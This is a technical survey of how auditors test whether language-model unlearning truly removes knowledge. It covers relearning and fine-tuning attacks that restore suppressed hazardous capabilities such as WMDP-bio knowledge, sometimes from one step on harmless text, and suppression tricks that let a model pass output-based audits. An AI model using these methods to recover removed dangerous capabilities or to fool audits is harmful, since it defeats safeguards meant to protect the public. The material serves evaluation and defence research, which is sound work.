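Fine-tuning is the most direct test of whether a capability can come back, because it is what an attacker with the weights would do. The auditor trains the unlearned model briefly on a few examples and then questions it. The recovered answers can't have come from the original model, because nothing passes from it into the audited one, but they could have come from the training examples. If the auditor trains a model on 200 cricket questions and then asks the same 200 questions, correct answers show only that the model can memorize.

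### Training on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) splits the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V, chosen so that the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T. The auditor fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. One of the paper's datasets asks in which year various twentieth-century events happened. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help a model work out that Pac-Man was released in 1980. If a model trained on the Juan Carlos date and several hundred others can again correctly date Pac-Man and most of the other events in V, it must have kept those dates in its weights.

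The method works if unlearning hid the facts in T and V in the same way. For example, unlearning might have trained the model to answer any question about dates wrongly. Training on T would reverse this, and the model would answer questions about V correctly too. But if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T may leave the facts in V hidden, and the auditor would wrongly report that they had been removed.

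Deeb and Roger also define what complete removal would mean. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights of the trained model and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, and the training data gave that year, the weights after successful unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. High accuracy on V after training on T shows that the condition fails. Low accuracy doesn't show that it holds, because a stronger attack might have succeeded.

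The auditor should give the same training to two other models. The original model shows what score to expect when nothing is hidden, and a reference model that never knew T or V shows how much the training itself teaches. Deeb and Roger's measure compares the unlearned model with the original:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $A$ is a model's accuracy on V after training on T. This ratio doesn't fall to zero when the knowledge is gone, since a model can still guess. Subtracting the reference model's accuracy corrects for that:

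$$\text{corrected recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose that after training on T, the original model answers 75% of the cricket questions in V correctly and the reference model 38%. An unlearned model that reaches 70% has a recovery rate of 93%, or 86% after the correction. One that reaches 40% has a recovery rate of 53%, which suggests that it kept half its knowledge of cricket, but the correction lowers the rate to 5%.

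### The 88% result

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They used plain statements of the facts for unlearning, then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions (T) and tested it on 157 others (V). T is larger than a few-shot training set, but this doesn't compromise the test because the facts are independent, so T contains no information about V.

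For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, counting only unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. The facts tested were historical dates, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and part of WMDP. Correcting for guessing would make little difference. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, and the corrected rate would be 81% with a reference score of 25%. Even when RMU was made strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the dates.

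The result was different for facts that Deeb and Roger had taught the model. They made up names, gave each a random birth year, fine-tuned the model on them and then unlearned them. Recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Here they could compare against a model that had never seen the birth years, which scored at most 31.2% after training on T, so a recovery rate below 35% is close to no recovery. They suspect that a short round of fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to unlearn. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

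They also built what is in effect a suppressed anchor. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which left the weights that had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but was 82% on other invented people's birthdays, so the unlearning had suppressed particular people's birthdays and not birthdays in general. Training on T quickly brought accuracy on the suppressed birthdays back up to 83%. The test therefore found knowledge they knew was there, in a case they had designed to be hard, though they tried only one such construction.

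### How little the training text has to contain

A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that the training text need not come from the forget set. They call this attack benign relearning. In one experiment, they made a model forget passages from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general facts about the main characters, with no text from the passages. The model reproduced parts of the novel again. In another, they trained on Harry Potter text without any sentence that mentioned Hermione Granger, and the model began to give her name again. When the unlearning had been light, attacks of this second type succeeded more than 70% of the time.

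In a toy experiment by Hu and colleagues, recovery depended on how often the forgotten material had appeared in the original data and on the text used for retraining. They had a model memorize lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original data, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and never if it had occurred once. Retraining on gibberish recovered the pair in 9% of tests, and retraining on lists of women's names recovered it in 20%. An auditor who retrains on text only loosely tied to the forgotten facts will therefore recover less than an attacker who uses more closely related text.

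Hu and colleagues also tried the attack on WMDP, using text based on public articles that didn't answer the test questions. A judge model rated free-text answers from 1 to 10, and the average for a model treated with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2. Some of that rise may reflect fluency rather than knowledge, since the unlearned model's printed example is barely readable. For RMU, the attack easily restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions, so the result depended on the scoring method.

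*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning RMU models on ten unrelated examples recovered most of their hazardous capabilities.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved checkpoints along the way. These checkpoints and one public model gave them 65 models in total. The original model scored 70% on WMDP-bio, and the best checkpoint from each method scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest attack on each of these checkpoints' weights or activations raised its score to between 57% and 71%, with one exception.

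A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless text can hardly teach a model specialist knowledge, so this is better evidence of suppression than a longer attack on the forget set would be. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning lasted at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy doesn't affect the one-step result.

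The exception was TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The TAR-trained model reached only 36%, and just one of nine fine-tuning settings raised its score by more than ten points. This resistance is much less impressive given that the model could barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 out of 1 on a test of longer answers, while the original model scored 0.78.

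*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* used fine-tuning to test which lost abilities were gone permanently. Gradient ascent over 100 successive unlearning requests, at a low learning rate, cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 16.8%, but retraining brought it back to 80.8%. At a learning rate ten times higher, accuracy fell to zero and retraining recovered only 2%, but the unlearning had also removed everything the model was supposed to keep.

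Most of these runs retrained the model on the forget set and then tested it on the same set, so we can't distinguish recovery from new learning. New learning would also explain why several models ended up more accurate than the original, by as much as 4.9 points. The paper suggests instead that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the model's features. We can't tell which explanation is right without a comparison model that had never been trained on the data.

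The same paper found one case of targeted forgetting that looked permanent. Restricting a method called WAGLE to the most influential weights cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated data recovered less than four points. In a milder version, retraining on part of the retain set recovered nine of the 41 lost points. Neither test retrained on any of the forget set, although a tenth of it was enough to restore performance in the main experiments. An attacker who has some of the forgotten material might well do better, so the forgetting was shown to be "irreversible" only for the kinds of retraining data tested.

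### Eight Perl examples

The most thorough recent study is *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), from the AI company Reflection. Proud and Fram looked for a way to delete a capability from a finished model so that the deletion would survive fine-tuning and leave neighboring skills intact. They used harmless capabilities as stand-ins for hazardous ones, on public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. None of the methods they tried met all their requirements.

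Proud and Fram's main test of a skill was programming in Perl. They ran each program the model wrote against a set of tests, and counted an edit as clean only if it lowered the pass rates in Python and Bash, two related languages, by less than ten points each and barely affected ordinary text. RMU was hard to control when applied to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell gradually to 45.5%, then dropped to 11.4% within six training steps. When they applied RMU to a single layer, Perl performance declined smoothly, and all five runs produced a clean checkpoint that had lost at least half of the model's Perl performance.

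After training on eight examples, all five of those models regained at least half of the performance they had lost. This result is striking but limited as evidence that the skill was hidden. The edits aimed to remove only about half of the performance, so the models could still write a good deal of Perl before the attack. Proud and Fram also had no comparison model that knew Python but had never seen Perl. Such a model might learn some Perl from eight examples, though probably much less than the edited models regained.

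Another method recovered facts without further training. Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions, and to give a wrong place name if someone removed the refusals. Both refused all 159 test questions. A much smaller model then proposed candidate answers, and the experimenters asked the two models about each one, in the form "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" When the true answer was among the candidates, the models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the untouched model. Some of this accuracy came from the small model, however. Over all 159 facts, the two models' choices were right 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most frequent answer was right 85.2% of the time.

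The evidence from RMU is cleaner. After each of eight RMU edits at layer 27, the model ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of facts. But ranking the candidates by the probability of "Yes" put the right answer first for every fact in all eight runs. All eight edits damaged other abilities more than the study allowed, so they would have failed as removals anyway. A relearning test that scores only one format can miss answers like these both before and after the training.

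Proud and Fram's most practical finding concerns rounding. Developers often train in 32-bit numbers and release the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.0123, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than half that disappears when somebody saves the model:

$$\text{bf16}(w + \Delta w) = w \quad \text{if } |\Delta w| < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spacing}$$

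Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 move a weight by roughly 0.00001. That change is lost, but the 0.0001 change from a learning rate ten times higher is kept.

They measured the effect of rounding by retraining one of the single-layer Perl models. With eight examples at the lowest learning rate, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when they tested the model in 16 bits (95% confidence interval 51% to 107%). At learning rates of 0.00001 and above, almost all of the measured recovery remained. An attacker can therefore avoid the problem by raising the learning rate, but an auditor who trains at a low rate and saves the result in bf16 could miss a capability that the training had recovered. Rounding can also undo part of the unlearning. In two early runs, the drop in the probability of correct Perl was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit models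 they came from. The arithmetic used to run the models changed along with the stored weights, so rounding may not account for all of either effect. Auditors should test the file that the developer releases, in the precision that its users will run.

### Models that never absorbed the material

Keeping the material out of training protects much better against fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. They then fine-tuned the models on the WMDP-bio forget set for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

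The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this fine-tuning as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that redirects the activations on hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge. However, filtering didn't stop the models from using a passage that contained the answer. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with such passages, every defense they tested failed.

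Filtering produces one model with one fixed gap in its knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same protection by training a model with parts that the developer can remove. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. The virology neurons, for example, learn from all the virology text in training, while the shared weights learn from only some of it. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology. AE Studio carried out the work with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary and says that no Claude model uses the method.

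Roland and colleagues tested recovery by fine-tuning on 512 sequences, about half a million tokens. They measured how well each model predicted text on the removed subject and expressed the score as the share of normal training that would give the same result. An 800-million-parameter GRAM model with its modules deleted resisted recovery about as well as models trained without the data. Fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model maximally uncertain on the forget set. GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. Its score on the removed subjects, where lower is better, was equivalent to 60% of normal training, against 85% for filtering.

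The table compares the fine-tuning in these studies. They used different subjects, models and scores, so it gives only a rough ordering.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight unlearning methods, 8 billion parameters (Che and colleagues) | 1 step on 64 harmless passages | Six regained over 25 points on WMDP-bio |
| Single-layer RMU on Perl, 8 billion parameters (Proud and Fram) | 8 examples | All five regained at least half the loss |
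| MaxEnt, 800 million parameters (Roland and colleagues) | About 0.5 million tokens | Mostly reversed |
| GRAM with modules deleted, 800 million parameters (Roland and colleagues) | About 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtering |
| Filtered pretraining, 6.9 billion parameters (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |

The attack on the filtered models used about 600 times as many tokens as the attack on GRAM, so nobody knows yet whether deleting modules would withstand an attack that long. Roland and colleagues expect a larger fine-tuning budget to recover some of the capability, even in filtered models. They also found that resistance increased with model size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but part of that trend may be because they kept the attack at 512 sequences while the training data grew.

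### When a failed attack proves little

A relearning test can miss retained knowledge because the auditor trained the model badly. Proud and Fram's retraining grid covered five learning rates and four example counts, from 8 to 512, with three repeats of each combination. At the highest rate, no example count gave measurable recovery in all three repeats. At the next highest, only the runs with eight examples did. The three lower rates did so at every count. An auditor who had tried only the highest rate could have concluded that the skill was gone, whichever example count they used.

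Longer training can also weaken the attack. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked less well after 40 steps than before, so the auditor should test the model at several points during training, not just at the end. Deeb and Roger had to try many learning rates and training lengths to defeat RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning difficult, but they eventually got the protected model to do as well as the original after the same training.

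Trying many fine-tuning settings and reporting the best result raises the risk of a false positive. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested after each of six passes through T, and reported the best accuracy on V. With 157 questions, a model that only guesses could easily reach 30% on the best of those 36 tests. Their reference model's 31.2% (49 correct answers) is therefore consistent with guessing. To correct for this, the auditor can choose the settings on a third set of facts, or run the whole search on the reference model too, so that its score gets the same boost.

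A failed attack on the audited model is informative only if the same attack works on a model known to retain a hidden capability. Proud and Fram left out the recovery test for one editing method because their attacks couldn't restore even half of what ordinary RMU had removed from the same model. For PISCES, a method that edits features related to a chosen concept, the attacks restored most of the comparison models treated with RMU but not the PISCES models. This isn't clear evidence that PISCES succeeded, because several models also resisted recovery when they applied the same kind of edit to randomly chosen features, although those random edits had removed less.

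Such resistance could mean that the edit has made the model worse at learning in general. Proud and Fram checked this by teaching the PISCES models eight invented facts. The edited models learned five and the unedited model learned six, which rules out a complete failure to learn but not a milder one. The auditor can run the same check with facts about a few invented cricketers.

A badly damaged model may also fail to recover because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that three unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had lost their general abilities regained at most 1.2 points on the forgotten subject. Their low recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

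### When a higher score is not recovery

The same study found the opposite in another damaged model, a version of Zephyr-7B treated with gradient ascent. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the forgotten subject by 16.5 points, but its accuracy on general questions rose by 28 points, from 26.3% to 54.5%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* concludes that the training partly repaired a broken model rather than restoring the targeted knowledge. The auditor therefore also has to test general knowledge before and after fine-tuning, and treat any gain on the forgotten subject with suspicion if the other scores rise with it.

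Accuracy gains are also a poor way to compare two unlearned models. If a relearning attack raises one model's accuracy from 25% to 55% and another's from 45% to 60%, the first gains twice as much, but the second ends up more accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends comparing accuracy after the attack, between checkpoints that had nearly the same accuracy before it.

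Leakage from T to V is harder to spot. An early version of Deeb and Roger's paper reported that training on T recovered the invented birthdays after all three unlearning methods. A reviewer's question about duplicate names then revealed that a few names appeared more than once, with different birthdays. Once the duplicates were removed, retraining no longer recovered most of the facts for two of the three methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. The cricket audit therefore needs the same grouped split here as for the probe.

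Removing overlap can eliminate most of a benchmark's questions. WMDP has 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, many of which draw on the same facts. Deeb and Roger dropped questions that tested skills, as well as any whose wording was too similar to another's, and kept 785. Most of the questions they dropped were probably fine, but losing good questions did less harm than keeping ones that overlapped.

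Questions about unrelated facts can still share clues in how they are written. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio. A model that knows no biology could learn this rule from T and apply it to V, and the auditor would see a score 21 points above guessing. The same clue weakens some of the probing evidence reported earlier. The per-option probes on the RMU and ELM models scored 48% and 51%, barely more than this rule does, and a probe could plausibly read an answer's length from the activations.

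O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a filtered model on deliberately false biology documents. The documents should have taught it nothing true, but its score on the hazardous questions often went up. They suspect that the training made the model better at exploiting patterns in the questions. To limit this, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second format that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. In one of their attacks on activations, the filtered models improved on multiple-choice questions but not in this second format, which again suggests that they were exploiting the test format.

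For skills, the auditor can't avoid leakage by choosing the examples carefully. All Perl programs share syntax, so T is informative about V however the programs are split. For this reason, Deeb and Roger accept that their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding. The auditor then has to rely entirely on the reference model to distinguish recovery from learning. Roland and colleagues trained suitable reference models on a small scale, using data that included other programming languages but not Lisp, and then fine-tuned them on the missing material. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, which differ mainly in whether they were trained on the relevant text. An auditor can unlearn the subject from a copy of the unfiltered model, give all three models the same fine-tuning, and measure how much better the unlearned model then performs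 than the filtered one.

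## How often each test misses retained knowledge

A test's false-negative rate, or miss rate, is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{models that retain the knowledge but pass the test}}{\text{models that retain the knowledge}}$$

Measuring how often a test misses retained knowledge requires models that are known to retain it. Nobody knows which ordinary unlearned models do, so researchers have to build models with known contents. Kaleem did this for probes and relearning tests on two small language models.

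### Building models with known contents

Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve, so a random guess is right 8.3% of the time. The models were to learn and then forget 48 of these people, learn and keep 60, and never see the remaining 48. Each city's name is a single token, so a probe, an output score and a relearning test can all test for the same fact. The base models were GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Qwen3-0.6B-Base (596 million).

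The present anchor is a model trained until it answered almost every question about the 108 people it was taught. The absent anchor is the same base model trained for the same length of time, but without the 48 people to be forgotten. It got 2% to 6% of their cities right. Kaleem trained three versions of the absent anchor from different random seeds.

To make a suppressed anchor, Kaleem took the present anchor and applied NPO to its upper layers only. With blocks (layers) 0 to $k-1$ frozen, the residual stream after block $k-1$ is the same as before for every prompt $x$:

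$$h_{k-1}^{\text{suppressed}}(x) = h_{k-1}^{\text{present}}(x)$$

The five anchors had only their final blocks retrained, so their lower layers still encode the cities, however badly the models answer. On GPT-2, which has 12 blocks, one anchor had the last block retrained and another had the last three. On Qwen3, which has 28, two had the last block retrained and one had the last seven.

Comparing these models is fair only if they have forgotten a similar amount and are similarly damaged. Kaleem therefore took the earliest checkpoint from each run that had at most 15% accuracy on the forgotten people, at least 80% of the present anchor's accuracy on the kept people, and perplexity no more than 1.2 times the present anchor's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

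The suppressed anchors met these conditions easily, but ordinary unlearned models often did not. Gradient difference never met them on either model. RMU never met them on GPT-2 and only just did on Qwen3, with a perplexity ratio of 1.195. NPO met them with two of three seeds on GPT-2, but on Qwen3 Kaleem had to relax the perplexity limit to 1.35 to include all three seeds. This left six ordinary unlearned models to compare with the anchors.

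Every test gives each of the 48 forgotten people a score. Kaleem compared a model's scores $s_i$ with the absent anchor's scores $t_j$ using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher on the model under test than a randomly chosen person does on the absent anchor, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{48^2}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\sum_{j=1}^{48}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i>t_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=t_j]\Big)$$

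At a value of 0.5, the test cannot distinguish the model from one that never learned the facts. A value of 0.8 is strong evidence about a whole model because it combines results for 48 people, even though the test would misjudge many of them individually.

### Results on the suppressed anchors

Accuracy on the training prompts gave the suppressed anchors an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.55, so an auditor who saw only the answers would have taken them for models that had never learned the facts. This result is almost guaranteed by the way Kaleem chose the checkpoints. If each person's score were simply right or wrong, the AUROC would be

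$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(a-b)$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the model under test and $b$ the absent anchor's. With $a$ capped at 15% and $b$ at 2% to 6%, the result can't be much above 0.56. Paraphrased questions are better evidence because they played no part in choosing the checkpoints. They gave 0.51 to 0.58.

Tests of the models' internals did much better. Besides probes and relearning, Kaleem used the logit lens, which needs no labels and applies a model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream partway through the network. In the relearning test, Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the forgotten people and compared the gain in accuracy on the other half with the gain from fine-tuning on people no model had been taught. The table gives the AUROCs.

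| Test | Suppressed anchors (5) | NPO, GPT-2 (2) | NPO, Qwen3 (3) | RMU, Qwen3 (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last block | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.61 (all probed blocks) | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.51 and 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.61 and 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.82 |

The other two absent anchors on each base model scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on probes and the logit lens, so differences between random seeds can't explain the suppressed anchors' results. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one absent anchor per base model, so nobody knows how much that test's scores vary between models that never learned the facts.

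Models with known contents can also expose a test that doesn't work. An earlier version of the study counted a change as specific to the forgotten people if the model's activations for them moved at least 1.5 times as far as its activations for people it was never taught about. Kaleem tried this rule on LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a concept. After LEACE, probe accuracy was zero at every layer, but the ratio on GPT-2 was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the rule rejected a genuine removal. On Qwen3, the rule accepted a suppressed anchor with 27 of its 28 blocks unchanged. The distance activations move is evidently a poor guide to the information they still carry.

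### Where probes and relearning disagree

Kaleem concludes that, on the six ordinary unlearned models, probes score the forgotten facts at the same level as in a model never taught them, while relearning still detects them. For RMU, the probe at the last block scored exactly 0.50, but the relearning score was 0.82, higher than that of any suppressed anchor.

For NPO on Qwen3, the disagreement is much less clear. The last-block probe scores (0.57 to 0.62) and the relearning scores (0.58 to 0.61) cover almost the same range. They contrast when Kaleem rescales both tests so that 0 is the absent anchor's average and 1 is the present anchor's. The NPO models then score 0.01 to 0.11 on probes at block 21 and 0.70 to 0.84 on relearning. But the present anchor already answers everything correctly, so it has little accuracy to gain from relearning, and dividing by such a small gain makes the scale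 unreliable. The RMU model, for example, scores 3.2 on it, and Kaleem acknowledges the instability.

The AUROCs are also uncertain because each is based on only 48 people. For an AUROC near 0.6, the 95% interval extends about 0.11 either way if no scores are tied, and about 0.07 if each person's fact either comes back completely or not at all. The number of ties therefore determines whether the intervals for the three NPO models on Qwen3 and the weaker one on GPT-2 include 0.5. The intervals for the other GPT-2 model (0.69) and for RMU (0.82) clearly exclude 0.5. All five suppressed anchors exceed 0.5 by more than this uncertainty on every internal test.

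### From scores to miss rates

Probes caught all five suppressed anchors, but five models are too few to establish a low miss rate. If a test catches all $n$ models, the exact binomial 95% interval for its miss rate runs from zero to

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}$$

which is 52% for $n=5$. Getting this upper limit below 10% would take 36 suppressed anchors, all of them caught.

If relearning is the ground truth, probes missed all six ordinary unlearned models on Kaleem's reading, which gives an interval of 54% to 100% for the miss rate. Only two of those models had clear relearning scores. Probes missed both, and counting only these two widens the interval to 16% to 100%. The logit lens also caught all five anchors, but it found raised scores in only one of the six other models, the one treated with RMU. Five misses out of six give an interval of 36% to nearly 100%.

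These calculations treat the models as independent draws, but several differ only in their random seed and all learned the same kind of fact, so the true uncertainty is larger. Pooling the anchors with the ordinary models would give probes a miss rate of six in eleven, but that figure would depend mostly on how many of each kind Kaleem built. A miss rate applies only to a particular way of hiding knowledge. The anchors are an easy case for probes because NPO could not change the layers where the facts were already readable.

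Relearning also detected retained knowledge in all five anchors, so its miss rate on them has the same interval, 0% to 52%. Including Deeb and Roger's suppressed model, described earlier, would make it six out of six and lower the upper limit to 46%. Relearning's miss rate can't be measured on the ordinary unlearned models while relearning is also the test used to decide whether they retained the knowledge.

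Relearning is a reasonable standard for the same reason as in Deeb and Roger's test, since one invented person's birth city provides no information about another's. However, Kaleem chose the first checkpoint at which each model's accuracy had fallen to about 15%, still above the absent anchor's 2% to 6%. Some of these models may have only partly forgotten the facts, and longer unlearning might have weakened the relearning effect.

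Whether the probe's result was a mistake also depends on what the developer claimed. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to those that encoded the facts, even after a linear classifier can no longer read the facts from the residual stream. If so, the result correctly supports a claim that the facts cannot be read out this way, but it is a false negative when an auditor uses it to support a claim that nobody can recover the capability.

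### Answers pushed below the never-taught level

Kaleem found over-suppression, a sign of unlearning, in every unlearned model, including the suppressed anchors. These models gave a person's true city of birth a far lower probability than the absent anchor did. A model that never learned where someone was born should not give the true city an especially low probability.

Kaleem measured this in nats, where each nat lower makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely. The absent anchors gave the right city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3. The two NPO models on GPT-2 averaged −33 and −36, and the suppressed anchors on Qwen3 averaged about −70. Even for RMU, which had the smallest drop, the right city was 7.8 nats below the absent anchor's level, or about 2,400 times less likely. The AUROC was 0.10 to 0.17 for every unlearned model, so the forgotten people almost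 always scored lower than they did on the absent anchor.

Part of this drop is due to general damage, since the right city also became less likely for people no model had been taught about. The table separates this damage from the rest of the drop.

| Unlearned models | Drop for people never taught (nats) | Further drop for forgotten people (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed anchors, GPT-2 | 10 and 14 | 9 and 23 |
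| NPO, GPT-2 | 16 and 17 | 8 and 10 |
| Suppressed anchors, Qwen3 | 13 to 21 | 39 to 44 |
| NPO, Qwen3 | 10 to 15 | 13 to 32 |
| RMU, Qwen3 | 1 | 7 |

The 95% interval for the further drop excludes zero for every model. Over-suppression is a warning sign that can be checked with only output probabilities and a reference model, and it appeared in all six models that probes had placed at the never-taught level.

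An unusually low probability for the correct answer is good evidence against a claim that an unlearned model is equivalent to one never taught the facts, because a model never taught them would not show this pattern. It doesn't establish whether the facts are still there, since a training method could erase a fact and then keep lowering the answer's probability. Kaleem had no unlearned model that was known to have lost the facts completely, so we don't know how often this signal would flag a successful removal.

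Kaleem's comparison between people does not show whether the right city's probability fell further than those of the other eleven cities for the same person. If it did, somebody could still find the answer in the outputs by choosing the least likely city. If all twelve fell by about the same amount, the model might only be recognizing the person's name. An auditor with four-option cricket questions can check how often the model ranks the right answer last. A rate well above the reference model's would show that the model still distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

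### How often output tests miss

Over-suppression disappears if a developer suppresses the answers by the right amount. Yang and Yeung (2026) tested this in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* as part of a larger calibration. They taught nonsense facts to nine open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using several random seeds, for a total of 45 cases. In each case, they also trained a reference model without the facts to be forgotten.

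The main output test measures how much the probability of a forgotten fact has changed since before the model was taught anything, and compares this with the change for facts the model never saw. It uses wordings that appeared in neither the teaching nor the unlearning. The test rejects the model if the forgotten facts are significantly more likely than the comparison suggests. The table shows the test's mistakes on models with known contents. The intervals are exact binomial intervals, and they are somewhat too narrow because models from the same family tend to behave alike.

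| Model under test | Right verdict | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the facts, no unlearning | Reject | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |
| Never taught the facts | Accept | 1 of 45 | 0% to 12% |
| Taught the facts, but a filter sends questions about them to the original base model | Reject | 10 of 45 | 11% to 37% |
| Taught the facts, but with 10 subtracted from the output scores of the forgotten answers | Reject | 28 of 45 | 47% to 76% |

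The last model only suppresses the knowledge: its weights are unchanged, and the subtraction happens after it has computed its scores. The test passes this model so often because it flags only answers that are too likely, and this model's answers can be far too unlikely. Adding a check for answers that are too unlikely caught many of these cases, but in 12 of the 45 (15% to 42%) the model passed every test that Yang and Yeung could run without training it. In those cases, the subtraction happened to make the answers about as likely as the reference model's. The amount subtracted was the same every time, so a developer who adjusted it for each model would presumably succeed more often. Yang and Yeung note that a relearning test would catch the suppression because the model relearns the facts immediately.

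Output tests commonly miss retained knowledge when an auditor reuses the developer's own wordings, which may be the only ones that the unlearning suppressed. Yang and Yeung studied unlearned models that closely matched a reference model, which had never learned the facts, on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, the unlearned models' loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than the reference model's, so they found the facts more likely and had retained them. Kaleem cites this figure as independent evidence of over-suppression, but it is evidence of retained knowledge. Yang and Yeung do support Kaleem's result elsewhere in the study, where they find that gradient ascent and NPO suppress forgotten facts well past the reference level.

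Having too few comparison facts can make a test useless. With $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-taught ones, a rank test can give no $p$-value smaller than

$$p_{\min} = 1\Big/\binom{m+n}{m}$$

With four unlearned facts and four never-taught facts, the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/70. Yang and Yeung tested up to 20 unlearned models at a time and corrected for this, so rejecting any model required a $p$-value of 1/400 or less. Their original design therefore could not reject any of its 820 unlearned models, however much they had retained. With 16 never-taught facts, the smallest possible $p$-value fell to 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models. Adding never-taught questions requires no further training.

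### Larger calibrations without suppressed models

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) calibrated many more metrics, but on the easier task of telling models that were taught a set of facts from models that were not. The facts were about invented authors, and the researchers trained 30 models of each kind from a Llama model with a billion parameters. They scored every model on each metric and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across 12 metrics.

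Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, scored highest, at 0.95. That score does not show that the metric would detect suppressed knowledge, because none of the 60 models contained any. Dorna and colleagues tested for this problem by retraining unlearned models on the forgotten facts. On their scale, 1 means that an unlearned model's score recovers no faster than a never-taught model's score rises. Truth Ratio scored 0.43, so models classed as unlearned by this metric often recovered much faster. They also tried probing as a stress test, but the probed models did badly on every metric and showed no clear pattern.

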